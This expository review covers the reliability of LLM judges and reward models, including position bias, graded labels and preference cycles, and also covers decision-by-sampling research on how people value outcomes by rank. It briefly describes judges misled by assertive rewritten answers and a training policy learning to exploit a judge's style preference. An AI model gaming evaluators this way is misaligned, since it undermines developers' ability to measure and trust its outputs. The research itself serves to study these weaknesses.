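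The rewritten answer won about 35% of the time when the judge compared the two answers, but only 9% of the time when the judge scored each from 1 to 7. The rates were similar for all three styles and for small and large judges. However, the questions were open-ended and a much stronger model did the rewriting, so some of the rewritten answers may really have been better.

Scores may also have been hard to flip because they were coarse. On pairs that followed their formatting instructions equally well, scores tied 85% to 93% of the time, while comparisons tied 2% to 7% of the time. Giving most answers the same score makes a judge hard to mislead but also of little use for ranking them.

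A further test by Tripathi and colleagues addresses this objection. They paired an answer that followed all its formatting instructions with one that broke one to three of them, using instructions that a program could check. Both methods usually picked the better answer, especially when the other broke several instructions. When the researchers made the worse answer more assertive, comparisons became much less accurate, particularly if it broke only one or two instructions. Scores remained about as accurate as before, so scoring was more robust on this task and could still tell good answers from bad ones.

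The judges gave their verdicts without writing out any reasoning, and the researchers suggest testing whether reasoning helps. Wang and colleagues ranked outputs with generative reward models that do reason first, so these models may be harder to mislead.

### Position bias

An LLM judge may also favour the output it reads first, or the one it reads second. Suppose it picks the first of two identical outputs 70% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this is equivalent to adding about 0.85 to the first output's reward. An output that would win 90% of the time without the bias then wins 95% of the time if it comes first and 79% if it comes second. The order matters much more for equally good outputs, which win 70% of the time in first place and 30% in second. Averaging over both orders gives 87% in the first case and 50% in the second, which removes most of the bias but doubles the number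 of calls.

Bansal and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 about each pair in both orders and recorded a tie if its verdict changed. They recorded ties for 47% of pairs, but this includes pairs that GPT-3.5 called equal, so the share of ties due to position bias is unknown. Tripathi and colleagues also combined both orders. They left out GPT models partly because these had a strong position bias and didn't provide the probabilities needed to correct it. The problem measured by their 35% figure therefore remains after correcting for order.

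*Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that inconsistent verdicts are concentrated in close pairs, which often matter least for recovering a ranking. Inconsistency is therefore less of a concern for a leaderboard of models that differ widely than for training, where a group of outputs from one policy may consist mostly of close pairs.

The effect also depends on the ranking method. If the new output always comes before the anchor, the bias raises the ranks of all new outputs, and GRPO removes most of this shift when it subtracts the group's mean. If a judge compares every pair in a fixed order, the outputs that come first gain an advantage over the others in their group, and subtracting the mean doesn't remove this advantage.

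Another problem is that when a judge sees more than two outputs at once, its ranking of two of them can change when a third is replaced. Tripathi and colleagues had two Llama models rank three outputs, then replaced one of the three. The order of the other two reversed in 7% to 11% of cases when the replaced output came last and in 14% to 17% when it came first. The judge in *RankBuffer* could be affected similarly because it reads all of a prompt's anchors together.

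### Graded comparisons

A judge who compares can also say how much better one output is. Meta's Llama team collected four strengths of preference, from "marginally better" to "significantly better", but its training for Llama 3 merged the top two and discarded the rest. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, propose giving each answer a number Z between 0 and 1 and training the reward model with the loss

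−Z · log σ(r − r') − (1 − Z) · log σ(r' − r)

where r and r' are the rewards of the two outputs. "Better" counts as 1, "same" as 0.5 and "worse" as 0. With only the first and last, this is the usual Bradley–Terry loss.

Liu and colleagues mainly assume that the label Z, averaged over raters, equals the share of people who prefer the first output. Z is 1 for "better", 0.5 for "same" and 0 for "worse". If the share is 70% and raters can only choose "better" or "worse", the labels have a variance of 0.21. If 40% of raters say "better" and 60% say "same", the average is still 0.7 but the variance is only 0.06. With two more levels at 0.2 and 0.8, it can fall to 0.02. Liu and colleagues prove that, under their assumption, graded labels never have a higher Rademacher complexity than two-way labels. Rademacher complexity measures how well a family of models can fit random noise. A lower value gives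 a better guarantee that a model will perform as well on new data as in training.

They tested this by training small Llama and Gemma reward models, with five runs per setting. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench, whose data differ from the training data.

| Labels | Llama (1 billion parameters) | Gemma (2 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 levels | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| 3 levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
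| 5 levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probabilities | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Most of the improvement came from adding a middle level. On data similar to the training data, accuracy differed by at most half a point. In a second experiment, the researchers varied the share of tied pairs from 0% to 75% while keeping the number of pairs constant. Ties had no consistent effect on RewardBench, but they greatly improved the predicted probabilities. Without ties, the reward models were much too confident, the same problem that unanimous votes cause.

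The researchers generated the labels from a larger reward model's scores in a way that satisfied the assumption. Human answers may not satisfy it. If everyone prefers an output that is only slightly better, five-level labels would record something like 75% or 80% instead of 100%. Liu and colleagues suggest telling raters that "slightly better" means 75% of people would agree, but this asks raters to predict other people's opinions as well as report their own.

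### When to compare and when to score

For people, comparing is usually better than scoring when a quality has no natural unit, when raters use scales differently, or when only the order matters. Scores are still needed to tell whether any of the outputs are good, since the best of eight bad answers wins every comparison. Zhao and colleagues order the paintings by comparison and set the scale with ratings that the experts agreed on.

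For LLM judges, the choice depends partly on which kind of error matters more. The ODRPO experiment measured random variation in scores, which a developer can reduce by averaging and which partly cancels over many training steps. The distractor experiments measured a consistent preference for certain styles, which averaging can't remove and a policy can learn to exploit. Scoring is therefore safer when the criterion is specific and checkable, such as following formatting instructions, and when outputs differ more in style than in substance. Comparing is more useful when outputs differ in substance but get similar scores, provided the judge sees each pair in both orders and can declare a tie.

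## Do people value outcomes by their rank?

Stewart, Chater and Brown (2006), in *Decision by sampling*, propose that people judge an amount of money only by comparing it with other amounts, and that its value to them is its rank among those amounts. On this view, people have no inner scale on which £500 has a fixed value.

The claim that people value outcomes by their rank is stronger than the claim that comparing is easier than scoring. Economists usually describe preferences with a utility function, a curve that converts each amount of money into its value to a person. In decision by sampling, this curve describes people's choices but doesn't exist in their heads, and it should change when the amounts they compare against change.

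### Counting favourable comparisons

When someone considers an amount x, other amounts come to mind, partly from the other options on offer and partly from memory. The person notes only whether x is larger or smaller than each one. The value of x is the share of comparisons that it wins:

F(x) = (1/N) Σ 1[x > x_i]

Here x_1 to x_N are the comparison amounts, and 1[x > x_i] is 1 if x is larger than x_i and 0 otherwise. *Decision by sampling* (Stewart, 2009), a later review with the same main title, gives the example of a £12 gain. If £1, £5, £33, £45 and £82 come to mind, £12 is larger than two of the five amounts, so its value is 0.4.

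If people compare an amount with random draws from memory, its average value is the share of all remembered amounts that are smaller. The number of draws affects only how much the value varies from one occasion to the next. With five draws, an amount that exceeds 60% of those in memory has a value from 0.4 to 0.8 about five times in six.

### How a skewed memory produces a concave curve

Stewart and colleagues assume that memory reflects what people encounter. To estimate which gains people remember, they took a random sample of one year's payments into current accounts at a UK bank. Small payments were far more common than large ones, so an increase from £20 to £120 moves a payment past many remembered payments, while an increase from £1,020 to £1,120 moves it past only a few. Value therefore rises steeply at first and then flattens, the concave shape economists use to explain why people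 avoid risk. A payment of £1,000 is worth less than twice as much as one of £500, so a sure £500 is better than an even chance of £1,000.

Payments out of the accounts were even more concentrated at small amounts. A small loss therefore ranks higher among remembered losses than an equal gain does among remembered gains, which could explain why losses often matter more to people. The researchers found a similar skew in 9,756 supermarket prices.

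They also applied the theory to probabilities. They counted how often 71 phrases such as "never" and "likely" describe probabilities in a large collection of English texts, and asked 40 people what number each phrase suggested. Phrases for very low and very high probabilities were the most common. Ranking therefore exaggerates differences near 0 and 1, and people seem to do the same when they choose between gambles.

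The theory predicts a curve for money similar in shape to those found in earlier experiments. Stewart fitted a power function, in which value is proportional to the amount raised to some exponent. For amounts up to about £1,500, the bank data gave an exponent of 0.47. The earlier experiments, some of which asked people how much money would make them twice as happy, gave exponents between 0.43 and 0.54.

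But the exponent falls to 0.11 when the fit includes the larger payments. With an exponent of 0.47, a payment has to be about 4.4 times as large to be worth twice as much, and with 0.11, more than 500 times as large. Stewart's explanation is that someone thinking about the price of a house recalls other large sums and not the price of a coffee. This is plausible, but it means the theory can't predict the curve until someone specifies which amounts come to mind.

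Stewart and Simpson also turned the theory into a model of choice in which people count favourable comparisons until one option is far enough ahead. The model correctly predicted which option most people preferred in 16 well-known choices between gambles, without any parameters fitted to those choices. But Stewart points out that the model resembles a formula that keeps only the signs of its weights, and such formulas often predict almost as well as formulas with exact weights. The model's success is therefore weak evidence that people count comparisons.

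### Range–frequency theory

Decision by sampling borrows from an older theory of how people assign things to categories such as "short" and "long". In the 1960s, the psychologist Allen Parducci proposed that people compromise between two principles. The range principle divides the distance between the smallest and largest items into equal parts. The frequency principle divides the items so that people use each category equally often, which makes an item's category depend on its rank. The judgement of an item is a weighted average:

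J = wR + (1 − w)F

R is the item's position in the range, (x − min)/(max − min), and F is the share of the other items it exceeds. The weight w is between 0 and 1. The table shows the result for the sample 10, 12, 14, 40, 50 with w = 0.5.

| Item | Range value R | Rank value F | Judgement J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 14 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 40 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
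| 50 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In a set of numbers running from 10 to 50, suppose 14 is the middle item. Its rank value is 0.5, but its range value is only 0.1 because it lies a tenth of the way up the range. Replacing 50 with 90 would leave its rank value unchanged and halve its range value to 0.05. A pure rank theory predicts that people would judge 14 the same as before, while range–frequency theory predicts that they would judge it lower.

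Stewart and colleagues argue that ranking alone can produce what looks like an effect of range. Suppose a share w of the comparison items comes from long-term memory and is spread evenly over the range, while the rest comes from the current sample. The share of comparisons that an item wins is then exactly wR + (1 − w)F, where R is the item's position within the range and F is its relative rank in the sample. This makes the theories hard to tell apart without knowing what people remember. The assumption of an even spread also fits badly with the explanation of the concave curve, which needs remembered amounts to be concentrated at the low end.

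### Is ranking an efficient code?

Bhui and Gershman (2018), in *Decision by Sampling Implements Efficient Coding of Psychoeconomic Functions*, give a reason why a brain with limited capacity might use ranks. Suppose a nerve cell has to represent an amount x by a signal y. The information that the signal carries about the amount is

I(x; y) = H(y) − H(y|x)

where H(y), the entropy of the signal, measures how unpredictable it is, and H(y|x) measures how unpredictable it remains once the amount is known. Without noise, the second term is zero, so the best code makes the signal as unpredictable as possible. It does this by using every signal equally often, and ranking has this effect.

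Suppose a cell has ten distinct signals for amounts up to £1,000, and 90% of the amounts it encodes are below £100. If each signal covers a £100 range, the cell sends its lowest signal 90% of the time. Even if the remaining amounts are spread evenly across the other nine signals, a signal carries only about 0.8 bits of information on average. If each signal instead covers a tenth of the amounts the cell encodes, the average is 3.3 bits.

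The drawback of the second code is that it gives every amount from £100 to £1,000 the same signal. Information in this sense counts every mistake equally, whether it is taking £3 for £4 or £200 for £900. The argument therefore explains why a system might rank amounts if it has to tell common ones apart, but not if it has to avoid expensive mistakes.

Ranking is also less efficient when only a few comparison amounts come to mind, because the value then jumps each time x passes one of them. Bhui and Gershman suggest smoothing the comparisons, so that an amount slightly above a remembered one gets a little more than half a win and an amount far above it gets a full win.

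The sample 10, 12, 14, 40, 50 illustrates the effect. Each comparison counts for 0 if x is at least h below the remembered number, counts for 1 if x is at least h above it, and rises linearly from 0 to 1 in between. The table shows how much two increases in x are worth.

| Smoothing width h | Increase from 10 to 14 | Increase from 14 to 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain ranking, ties count half) | 0.40 | 0.20 |
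| 10 | 0.12 | 0.34 |
| 40 | 0.05 | 0.325 |

With plain ranking, the small increase is worth twice as much as the large one. With the widest smoothing, the large increase is worth 6.5 times as much, the same ratio as under the range principle. Smoothing can therefore produce the mixture of rank and range that Parducci described.

Bhui and Gershman use this to explain why, in one experiment, the range mattered more when people had more response categories. With only a few categories, small errors rarely change the answer, so smoothing helps less.

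*Efficient sampling and noisy decisions* considers a system that represents a value by counting yes-or-no signals. The count is least noisy when nearly all the signals agree, so the code that carries the most information uses very high and very low probabilities of "yes" more often than ranking does. But when people judged numbers of items, decision by sampling fitted their behaviour better than this ideal code did. The researchers explain that learning the details of the environment takes resources, and that decision by sampling needs less of this information.

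### Changing the amounts people see

If people value money by rank, an experimenter should be able to change the value of £200 by changing the other amounts on offer. Stewart describes an experiment in which people chose between gambles with one of two sets of prizes:

- mostly low: £10, £20, £50, £100, £200, £500
- mostly high: £10, £310, £410, £460, £490, £500

Both sets have the same range, so only the ranks differ. The step from £10 to £100 covers three of the five ranks in the first set, while the much larger step from £10 to £310 covers only one in the second. Utility curves fitted to the choices were strongly concave for the first set, as the theory predicts. They were nearly straight for the second, although ranks within that set alone would give a curve that steepens as the amounts rise. Stewart attributes the difference to long-term memory, which adds many small amounts to the comparison.

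Another experiment reversed a preference directly. The critical choice was between a 30% chance of 100 points and a 40% chance of 75 points, which people could exchange for goods. Before making it, they made eight other choices:

| Condition | Probabilities seen earlier | Amounts seen earlier | Majority choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amounts far apart in rank | 10%, 20%, 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% | 75, 80, 85, 90, 95, 100 | 30% chance of 100 |
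| Probabilities far apart in rank | 30%, 32%, 34%, 36%, 38%, 40% | 25, 50, 75, 100, 125, 150 | 40% chance of 75 |

In the first condition, 75 and 100 are the lowest and highest amounts, while 30% and 40% are next to each other in the list of percentages. In the second, 75 and 100 are next to each other, while 30% and 40% are the lowest and highest percentages. The reversal in people's choices shows that the earlier numbers influenced them. But the numbers in each list are evenly spaced, so an item's position in the range is the same as its relative rank, and the result supports an explanation based on range just as well as one based on rank.

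The same problem affects a study of lottery tickets. People who held 21 tickets rated their chances of winning higher when five other players held 15, 14, 13, 13 and 12 tickets than when those players held 52, 6, 2, 2 and 5. The real chance was 24% in both cases, because the other players held 67 tickets in total. People with 21 tickets held more than all five rivals in the first case and more than four of them in the second. Their 21 tickets were also at the top of the range in the first case and less than halfway up it in the second.

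Ranking can also explain why adding an inferior option changes people's choices. Suppose people choose between an 83% chance of $12 and a 30% chance of $33. Adding a 78% chance of $10 makes the $12 gamble more popular, while adding a 25% chance of $30 makes the $33 gamble more popular. If each gamble is compared with the other two on both probability and amount, then with the $10 gamble added, the $12 gamble is higher in three comparisons and the $33 gamble in two. Adding the $30 gamble instead reverses these counts. Stewart acknowledges that some more detailed results on this effect seem to contradict the explanation.

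### Satisfaction with pay

Outside the laboratory, much of the evidence concerns pay. Stewart reports a 2008 study by Brown, Gardner, Oswald and Qian, who used a large survey of employees at many UK companies. After they allowed for absolute salary, employees' satisfaction with pay depended on their rank within the company and on where their salary fell between the company's lowest and highest. This supports the idea that people judge pay by a mixture of rank and range. However, the study is observational, so employees with a high rank may be more satisfied because their jobs are better in other ways.

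The researchers also found that more people quit at companies with many low salaries and a few high ones. Rank alone doesn't readily explain this, because employees' average relative rank is always one half, however a company distributes its salaries. Range gives a better explanation, because employees' average position between the lowest and highest salaries falls when most salaries are close to the minimum. Low absolute pay could also explain the finding.

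### Few values and many values

In *Decision by Sampling and Rank Order Effects in Value Judgement*, a doctoral thesis from the University of Nottingham, Mullett tested the theory with behavioural experiments, eye tracking and functional MRI brain scans. When the experiments used only a few values, people's choices followed rank. Cues showing which set of values applied could make the same person avoid risk on one trial and seek it on another.

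In two brain-imaging experiments, activity throughout the brain's reward network also followed a reward's rank in its current context, and Mullett found no region that represented its absolute financial value. This is evidence against a fixed scale for money. However, Bhui and Gershman cite a 2017 study of nerve cells that supports range over rank. The cells' responses rose linearly with value and adapted to the range of values, even when most values were at one end of it.

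Rank predicted people's judgments less well when they saw many values. In one experiment, 12 students estimated the monthly rent of 100 flats from five features, including floor size and distance from town. They saw the correct rent after each estimate and then went through all the flats again. The rents ran from £371 to £1,638, with most in the lower part of the range. The table shows how closely three predictors correlated with the students' estimates.

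| Predictor | Correlation with estimates |
|---|---|
| True rent | 0.847 |
| Rank of the true rent | 0.835 |
| Decision by sampling, applied to the five features | 0.779 |

True rent and its rank are too close to separate, because their correlation was 0.966. Decision by sampling did significantly worse than true rent. Mullett concludes that the theory predicts behaviour relatively poorly when people experience many more values than working memory can hold. A suitably weighted sum of the features was more accurate throughout these experiments.

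The rent experiment was a hard test for the theory in two other ways. The students received feedback in pounds, so they had good reason to learn absolute amounts. The version of decision by sampling in the table also gave all five features equal weight, although some affected the rent more than others. Its lower correlation may therefore be partly due to the equal weights rather than the use of ranks.

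Rank still mattered in some of Mullett's more complex experiments. When people chose between options with several features and Mullett skewed the values of one feature, they judged those values by rank. The details fitted better with people having a rough idea of the whole distribution, and didn't fit a process of recalling individual items and comparing with each. So people might use ranks without getting them the way decision by sampling describes.

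### Did the fitted curves mislead?

The experiments with two sets of prizes seemed to support the theory most directly. Stewart, Reimers and Harris published a series of them in 2015, and some sets of prizes even produced convex curves, the opposite of the usual shape. Alempaki, Canic and colleagues (2019) then ran 14 new experiments and reanalysed five of the original ones in *Reexamining How Utility and Weighting Functions Get Their Shapes*. They called this a quasi-adversarial collaboration because the seven researchers, including Stewart, came from economics and psychology and differed in how much of a stake they had in the competing theories.

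The researchers replicated the original result, finding the same changes in the fitted curves. But the changes also appeared in experiments redesigned so that decision by sampling predicted none. When they compared people's choices directly, without fitting curves, they found no sign of the effect.

A statistical problem could explain this. To estimate a utility curve, researchers must assume a formula for how people choose, including how they make mistakes. If the formula is wrong, the fitting procedure distorts the curve to compensate, by an amount that depends on which gambles people see. Alempaki and colleagues simulated people who chose by a form of expected utility theory, a standard economic model in which rank plays no role, and showed that using the wrong formula could plausibly produce the reported effect.

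### The preregistered test

Forsgren, Frimanson and Juslin (2025), in *A Preregistered Falsification Test of the Decision by Sampling Model*, designed an experiment to avoid these problems. They published their hypotheses and analyses in advance. Everyone faced the same test choices, so the researchers could compare choices without fitting a curve. They also kept the range of amounts almost the same in both groups. Several earlier experiments had changed rank and range together, so it was unclear which had influenced people.

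Participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk made 60 training choices. The amounts were mostly low for one group and mostly high for the other. Participants then made six test choices, such as one between a 60% chance of $4.00 and a 77% chance of $3.20, and rated the strength of each preference. A simulation of decision by sampling predicted that people who had seen mostly low amounts would choose the riskier option more often. The final analysis included 728 people.

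| Measure | After mostly low amounts | After mostly high amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Riskier options chosen | 45.2% | 44.2% |
| Preference for the riskier option (0 to 100) | 43.4 | 42.6 |

The groups were almost identical. The researchers calculated Bayes factors, which compare how likely the data are under models with and without an effect. The factors were 0.082 for choices and 0.079 for strength of preference, so the data were about 12 times as likely under the models without an effect.

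The experiment could detect other influences. Half the participants were shown the options as gambles and half as jobs with a given chance of payment. Among people with little experience of such jobs, about 29% chose the riskier option when the options were gambles and 62% when they were jobs. Forsgren and colleagues suggest that people may have believed they could improve their chance of payment by working carefully.

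With about 364 people in each training group, the difference between the groups has a standard error of around 3 percentage points. The result therefore makes a ten-point effect of rank very unlikely, but an effect of two or three points remains possible.

The test amounts may also have replaced the training amounts in memory, so that only the first test choice showed an effect. Forsgren and colleagues couldn't check this because they hadn't recorded the order of the test choices. They argue that an effect which disappears after one choice would rarely matter in everyday life.

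A weaker version of the rank theory could also be true, in which people compare amounts only with those in long-term memory. Sixty training choices would then have little effect. This version still uses everyday gains to explain the concave curve, but it no longer makes decision by sampling's most easily tested prediction.

Forsgren and colleagues limit their conclusion to choices between two risky options and call for replication by other laboratories. They also mention an experiment by Frydman and Jin (2021) that kept the range constant and found results consistent with decision by sampling. Even so, large and reliable effects of recent rank on choices between amounts of money now look unlikely.

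Some studies have found that rank affects how people rate single gambles on a seven-point scale, but those ratings may reflect how people use the scale. Someone who has just rated many poor gambles may call an average one "attractive" without being willing to give up anything more for it.

### Values learned from experience

The money experiments use amounts that people already understand. In reinforcement learning experiments, people choose repeatedly between unfamiliar symbols and learn from the payouts which ones are worth choosing. They usually learn the symbols in separate groups and later choose between symbols from different groups. If they learned only relative values, they may prefer the best symbol from a low-paying group to a symbol that paid more in a high-paying group.

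Bavard and Palminteri (2023), in *The Functional Form of Value Normalization in Human Reinforcement Learning*, compared two ways people might adjust payouts to context. Divisive normalisation divides each payout by a total or average for the group, so adding a third good option lowers the learned value of the best one. Range normalisation uses (x − min)/(max − min), so the best option keeps a value of 1 as long as the extremes stay the same. They varied the number of options and the range of payouts. The results contradicted divisive normalisation and supported range normalisation.

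This doesn't count against rank. In a group of two options, rank and range both give the better one 1 and the worse one 0. They also agree in a group of three if the middle option pays halfway between the others, as it did in this experiment. Researchers need skewed payouts to tell the two rules apart, such as the sample above, in which 14 has a range value of 0.1 and a rank value of 0.5.

In *Testing Models of Context-Dependent Outcome Encoding in Reinforcement Learning*, Hayes and Wedell (2023) report two experiments in which participants' pay depended on their choices. Models based on rank, range and other reference points made different predictions about those choices. The models that fitted best included rank, either alone or combined with range. Given these results and Bavard and Palminteri's, the most plausible account of learned values is a mixture of rank and range of the kind Parducci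 proposed, though the weight on each probably varies between tasks.

One possible reason rank would matter here and not in the preregistered test is that a new symbol has no value apart from the payouts people have seen, so they have to judge it by its context. A sum of $4 already has a meaning from years of earning and spending, and an hour of other choices may do little to change it.

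## Where do learned rewards fail to give a consistent order?

Ranking outputs assumes that they have an order. If a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no ranking agrees with all three verdicts. Even when the verdicts fit a ranking, that ranking may change when the other outputs in the comparison change or when an answer is reworded. It may also put a bad output first.

### How often do judges contradict themselves?

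A judge's verdicts form a cycle when it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A judge that tossed a coin for every pair would produce a cycle in 25% of triples, because two of the eight possible sets of verdicts are cycles. Several studies have measured how often LLM judges produce cycles. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, had four judges compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, used chat answers from AlpacaEval, and *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) used long answers to questions. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Voting with the Graph*, counted sets of four answers that contained at least one cycle.

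| Judge | Items compared | Share with a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | Three summaries (coherence) | 0.8% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | Three summaries (coherence) | 4.1% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | Three chat answers | 4.0–8.5% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Three chat answers | 21–23% |
| GPT-4o | Three long answers | 4.7% |
| Llama 4 | Three long answers | 12.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 | Three long answers | 15.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | Four answers | 5.0% |
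| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Four answers | 8.2% |

The rates depend on the task as well as the judge. GPT-4-Turbo's rate was 4.0% when the three answers came from models of clearly different strength and 8.5% when the models were about equally strong. Outputs from one policy are more like the second case. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found fewer cycles when the judge was stronger and when the researchers averaged a judge's graded verdicts instead of taking the most common one.

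Even a low rate of cycles per triple can affect many documents, because eight outputs contain 56 triples. Llama 3.1 70B produced cycles in only 0.8% of triples, but a third of the documents had at least one. For one document, Mistral Small produced 17 cycles, more than the 14 that coin tosses would produce on average.

A single wrong verdict can cause several cycles. If a judge orders eight outputs perfectly but prefers the worst to the best, that one mistake creates six cycles of three outputs. If it instead reverses two neighbours, they swap places and no cycle appears. Checking for cycles therefore detects only some errors. For example, a judge that always prefers the longer output never produces a cycle.

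### Noise or conflicting criteria?

Random mistakes are enough to produce cycles. Suppose three outputs have a true order and the judge gets each pair right with probability p, independently of the others. The probability of a cycle is then

p²(1 − p) + p(1 − p)² = p(1 − p)

With p = 0.95 this is 4.75%, almost exactly GPT-4o's rate on long answers. If this is the cause, asking the judge several times and taking the majority verdict should remove most cycles.

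Cycles can also arise without any randomness. Suppose a judge prefers whichever output is better on more of three criteria:

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A | B | C |
| Clarity | B | C | A |
| Completeness | C | A | B |

If output A beats B on accuracy and completeness, B beats C on accuracy and clarity, and C beats A on clarity and completeness, then preferring the output that wins on more criteria produces a cycle. Repeating the comparisons would produce the same cycle.

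Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested whether noise alone could explain inconsistent preferences. They asked seven open-weight models to compare 50 items in each of four tasks: judging jokes, choosing whom a runaway car should hit, and comparing city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. If a model has one underlying order and the same kind of noise affects every item, its preference for the best of three items over the worst should be at least as strong as its preference in either of the other two pairs. The models violated this condition by more than such noise could explain, even when the researchers kept the question's wording and the items' positions constant. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly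 preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues propose that a model's answers mix several consistent orders, as if different people answered on different occasions. Their mixture often predicted new choices better than a single order did. But in eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, the mixture reduced to a single order, so it can't explain the violations there. Noise that affects some items more than others could explain some of those violations.

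*Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) also found that models' moral choices often fit no single order. Neither study compared outputs for the same prompt, so they don't show how much of the inconsistency in training comes from noise.

A conventional reward model never produces a cycle because it gives each output one number. It may still have learned from preferences that contain one. For any scores,

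[r(A) − r(B)] + [r(B) − r(C)] + [r(C) − r(A)] = 0

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) uses this condition to show that no single reward can fit cyclic preferences. If 73% of raters prefer A to B, 73% prefer B to C and 73% prefer C to A, each reward gap should be about 1 and the three gaps should sum to about 3, but they must sum to 0 for any single reward. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three outputs the same score and predicts 50% for every pair.

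Some researchers keep the cycles instead. The models in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predict the preference for each pair from several numbers per output, so the prediction need not be a difference between two scores. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) tested this approach on artificial preferences in which one output beats three others that form a cycle. A single score can fit at most five of the six pairs. The paper's model learned both the top output and the cycle, but an earlier model failed to learn both when it had only two numbers per output. Such models don't directly rank outputs, but a developer can still calculate the share of reference outputs that each output beats.

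### Repairing cycles with the Kemeny rule

If a developer needs a ranking, the Kemeny rule chooses the one that contradicts the fewest verdicts. When the judge votes several times on each pair, the rule counts votes. Suppose the judge votes eight times per pair:

- A beats B by 7 to 1
- B beats C by 6 to 2
- C beats A by 5 to 3

The order A, B, C agrees with 7 + 6 + 3 = 16 of the 24 votes. The next best order, C, A, B, agrees with 14. The Kemeny rule therefore selects A, B, C, which contradicts the narrowest of the three majorities. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measures a judge's incoherence with a similar count, the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change to make its preferences consistent.

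Finding the best order is hard for large sets because the number of possible orders grows so fast. Wang and colleagues use a faster greedy method when they rank a group of outputs:

1. Take the undecided pair with the most lopsided vote and order it by the majority.
2. Add everything that follows. If A is above B and B is above C, then A is above C.
3. Repeat until every pair has an order, discarding any verdict that would create a cycle.

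In the example, this method orders A above B, then B above C, and discards the verdict for C over A. This gives the Kemeny order, but with four outputs the method can miss it. Suppose D beats A by 7 to 1, while A beats both B and C, and B and C both beat D, all by 6 to 2. The greedy method puts D above A first, then has to overrule two of the 6–2 verdicts. Putting A first and D last overrules only the 7–1 verdict and contradicts two fewer votes in total. A group of eight doesn't really need the approximation, since a computer can check all 40,320 orders.

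With only one vote per pair, the orders A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B tie under the Kemeny rule, because each contradicts one verdict. Picking one of them adds a distinction that the judge didn't make. Rewarding each output by its number of wins gives all three the same reward, which seems preferable.

Repair brought small gains in two studies. When Wang and colleagues removed it from their method, the policy's AlpacaEval 2 result fell by 0.6 points with the smaller reward models and 1.9 with the larger ones. Liu, Zhang and colleagues use a similar greedy method to find an order, discard the verdicts that contradict it and reward each output by its remaining wins minus losses. Over five training runs, a Qwen3-14B policy had a win rate of 52.9% on Arena-Hard with this reward, compared with 51.6% when all wins were counted. The difference is only about two standard errors, but repair also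 did better by 0.8 to 1.7 points in a further test with four versions of the judge's instructions.

Repairing cycles did not help Gupta and Kumar rank eight summarisation systems by coherence. Compared with counting wins, an exact version of the Kemeny rule brought the ranking closer to the human one for one judge, moved it further away for another and made no difference for the other two. Each change was equivalent to reversing the order of one pair of systems. A ranking of systems may have few cycles left to repair, whereas in training the ranking of each group of outputs affects the policy.

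### Hidden differences among raters

People who label data for a reward model often disagree for reasons that the data don't record, such as different tastes or instructions. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that in this case Bradley–Terry training orders outputs by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by adding up the share of comparisons it wins against every other option. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of all pairs and a model that can give each output any score.

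The reason is fairly simple. Apart from a small penalty on large scores, the best-fitting rewards satisfy

Σ σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ P(a preferred to b)

for every output a, where both sums run over the other outputs b. In other words, the number of wins that the model predicts for an output equals the number it actually gets. Predicted wins increase with the output's reward, so an output with more wins in total must have a higher reward.

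This can put the wrong output first. Suppose 60% of raters rank three outputs A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A.

| Output | Share against A | Share against B | Share against C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 |

Among three outputs, 60% of raters prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and all of them prefer B to C. B therefore gets the most votes in total, and the fitted reward model gives it a reward about 0.3 higher than A's, predicting that only 42% of raters prefer A to B. If developers leave C out of the training data, A gets the higher reward, even though the raters' preferences haven't changed.

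Once a reward model has given A and B fixed scores, changing the reference set can create or remove a tie between them but can't reverse their order. If A and B are instead compared directly with anchors, changing the anchors may reverse their order. The table shows the average share of anchors that A and B each beat when the anchors include equal numbers of A and B, with a tie counting as half a win. Each verdict comes from a random rater in the example, or from an LLM judge whose verdicts vary in the same way.

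| Share of anchors that are C | A beats | B beats |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55.5% | 50.5% |
| 20% | 56% | 56% |
| 40% | 57% | 67% |

B ranks above A whenever C makes up more than a fifth of the reference set. The order can therefore reverse during training if developers draw new anchors from the current policy and the policy stops producing outputs like C. A fixed reference set prevents the reversal, but its composition still determines the order.

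Taking the majority vote of many raters against each anchor would put A first no matter how common C was, but majority votes can form cycles. Ranking by total wins always produces an order, but that order depends on the other outputs.

Leaderboards that compare every model with the same opponent have this problem too. Xu and colleagues compared 20 models using GPT-4-Turbo as the judge and found that the ranking changed with the choice of opponent, even though the models' average win rates contained no cycles. Comparing all the models with each other and fitting Bradley–Terry scores raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes, from 95.0% to 96.4%. A reference set with varied outputs should similarly be safer than a single anchor.

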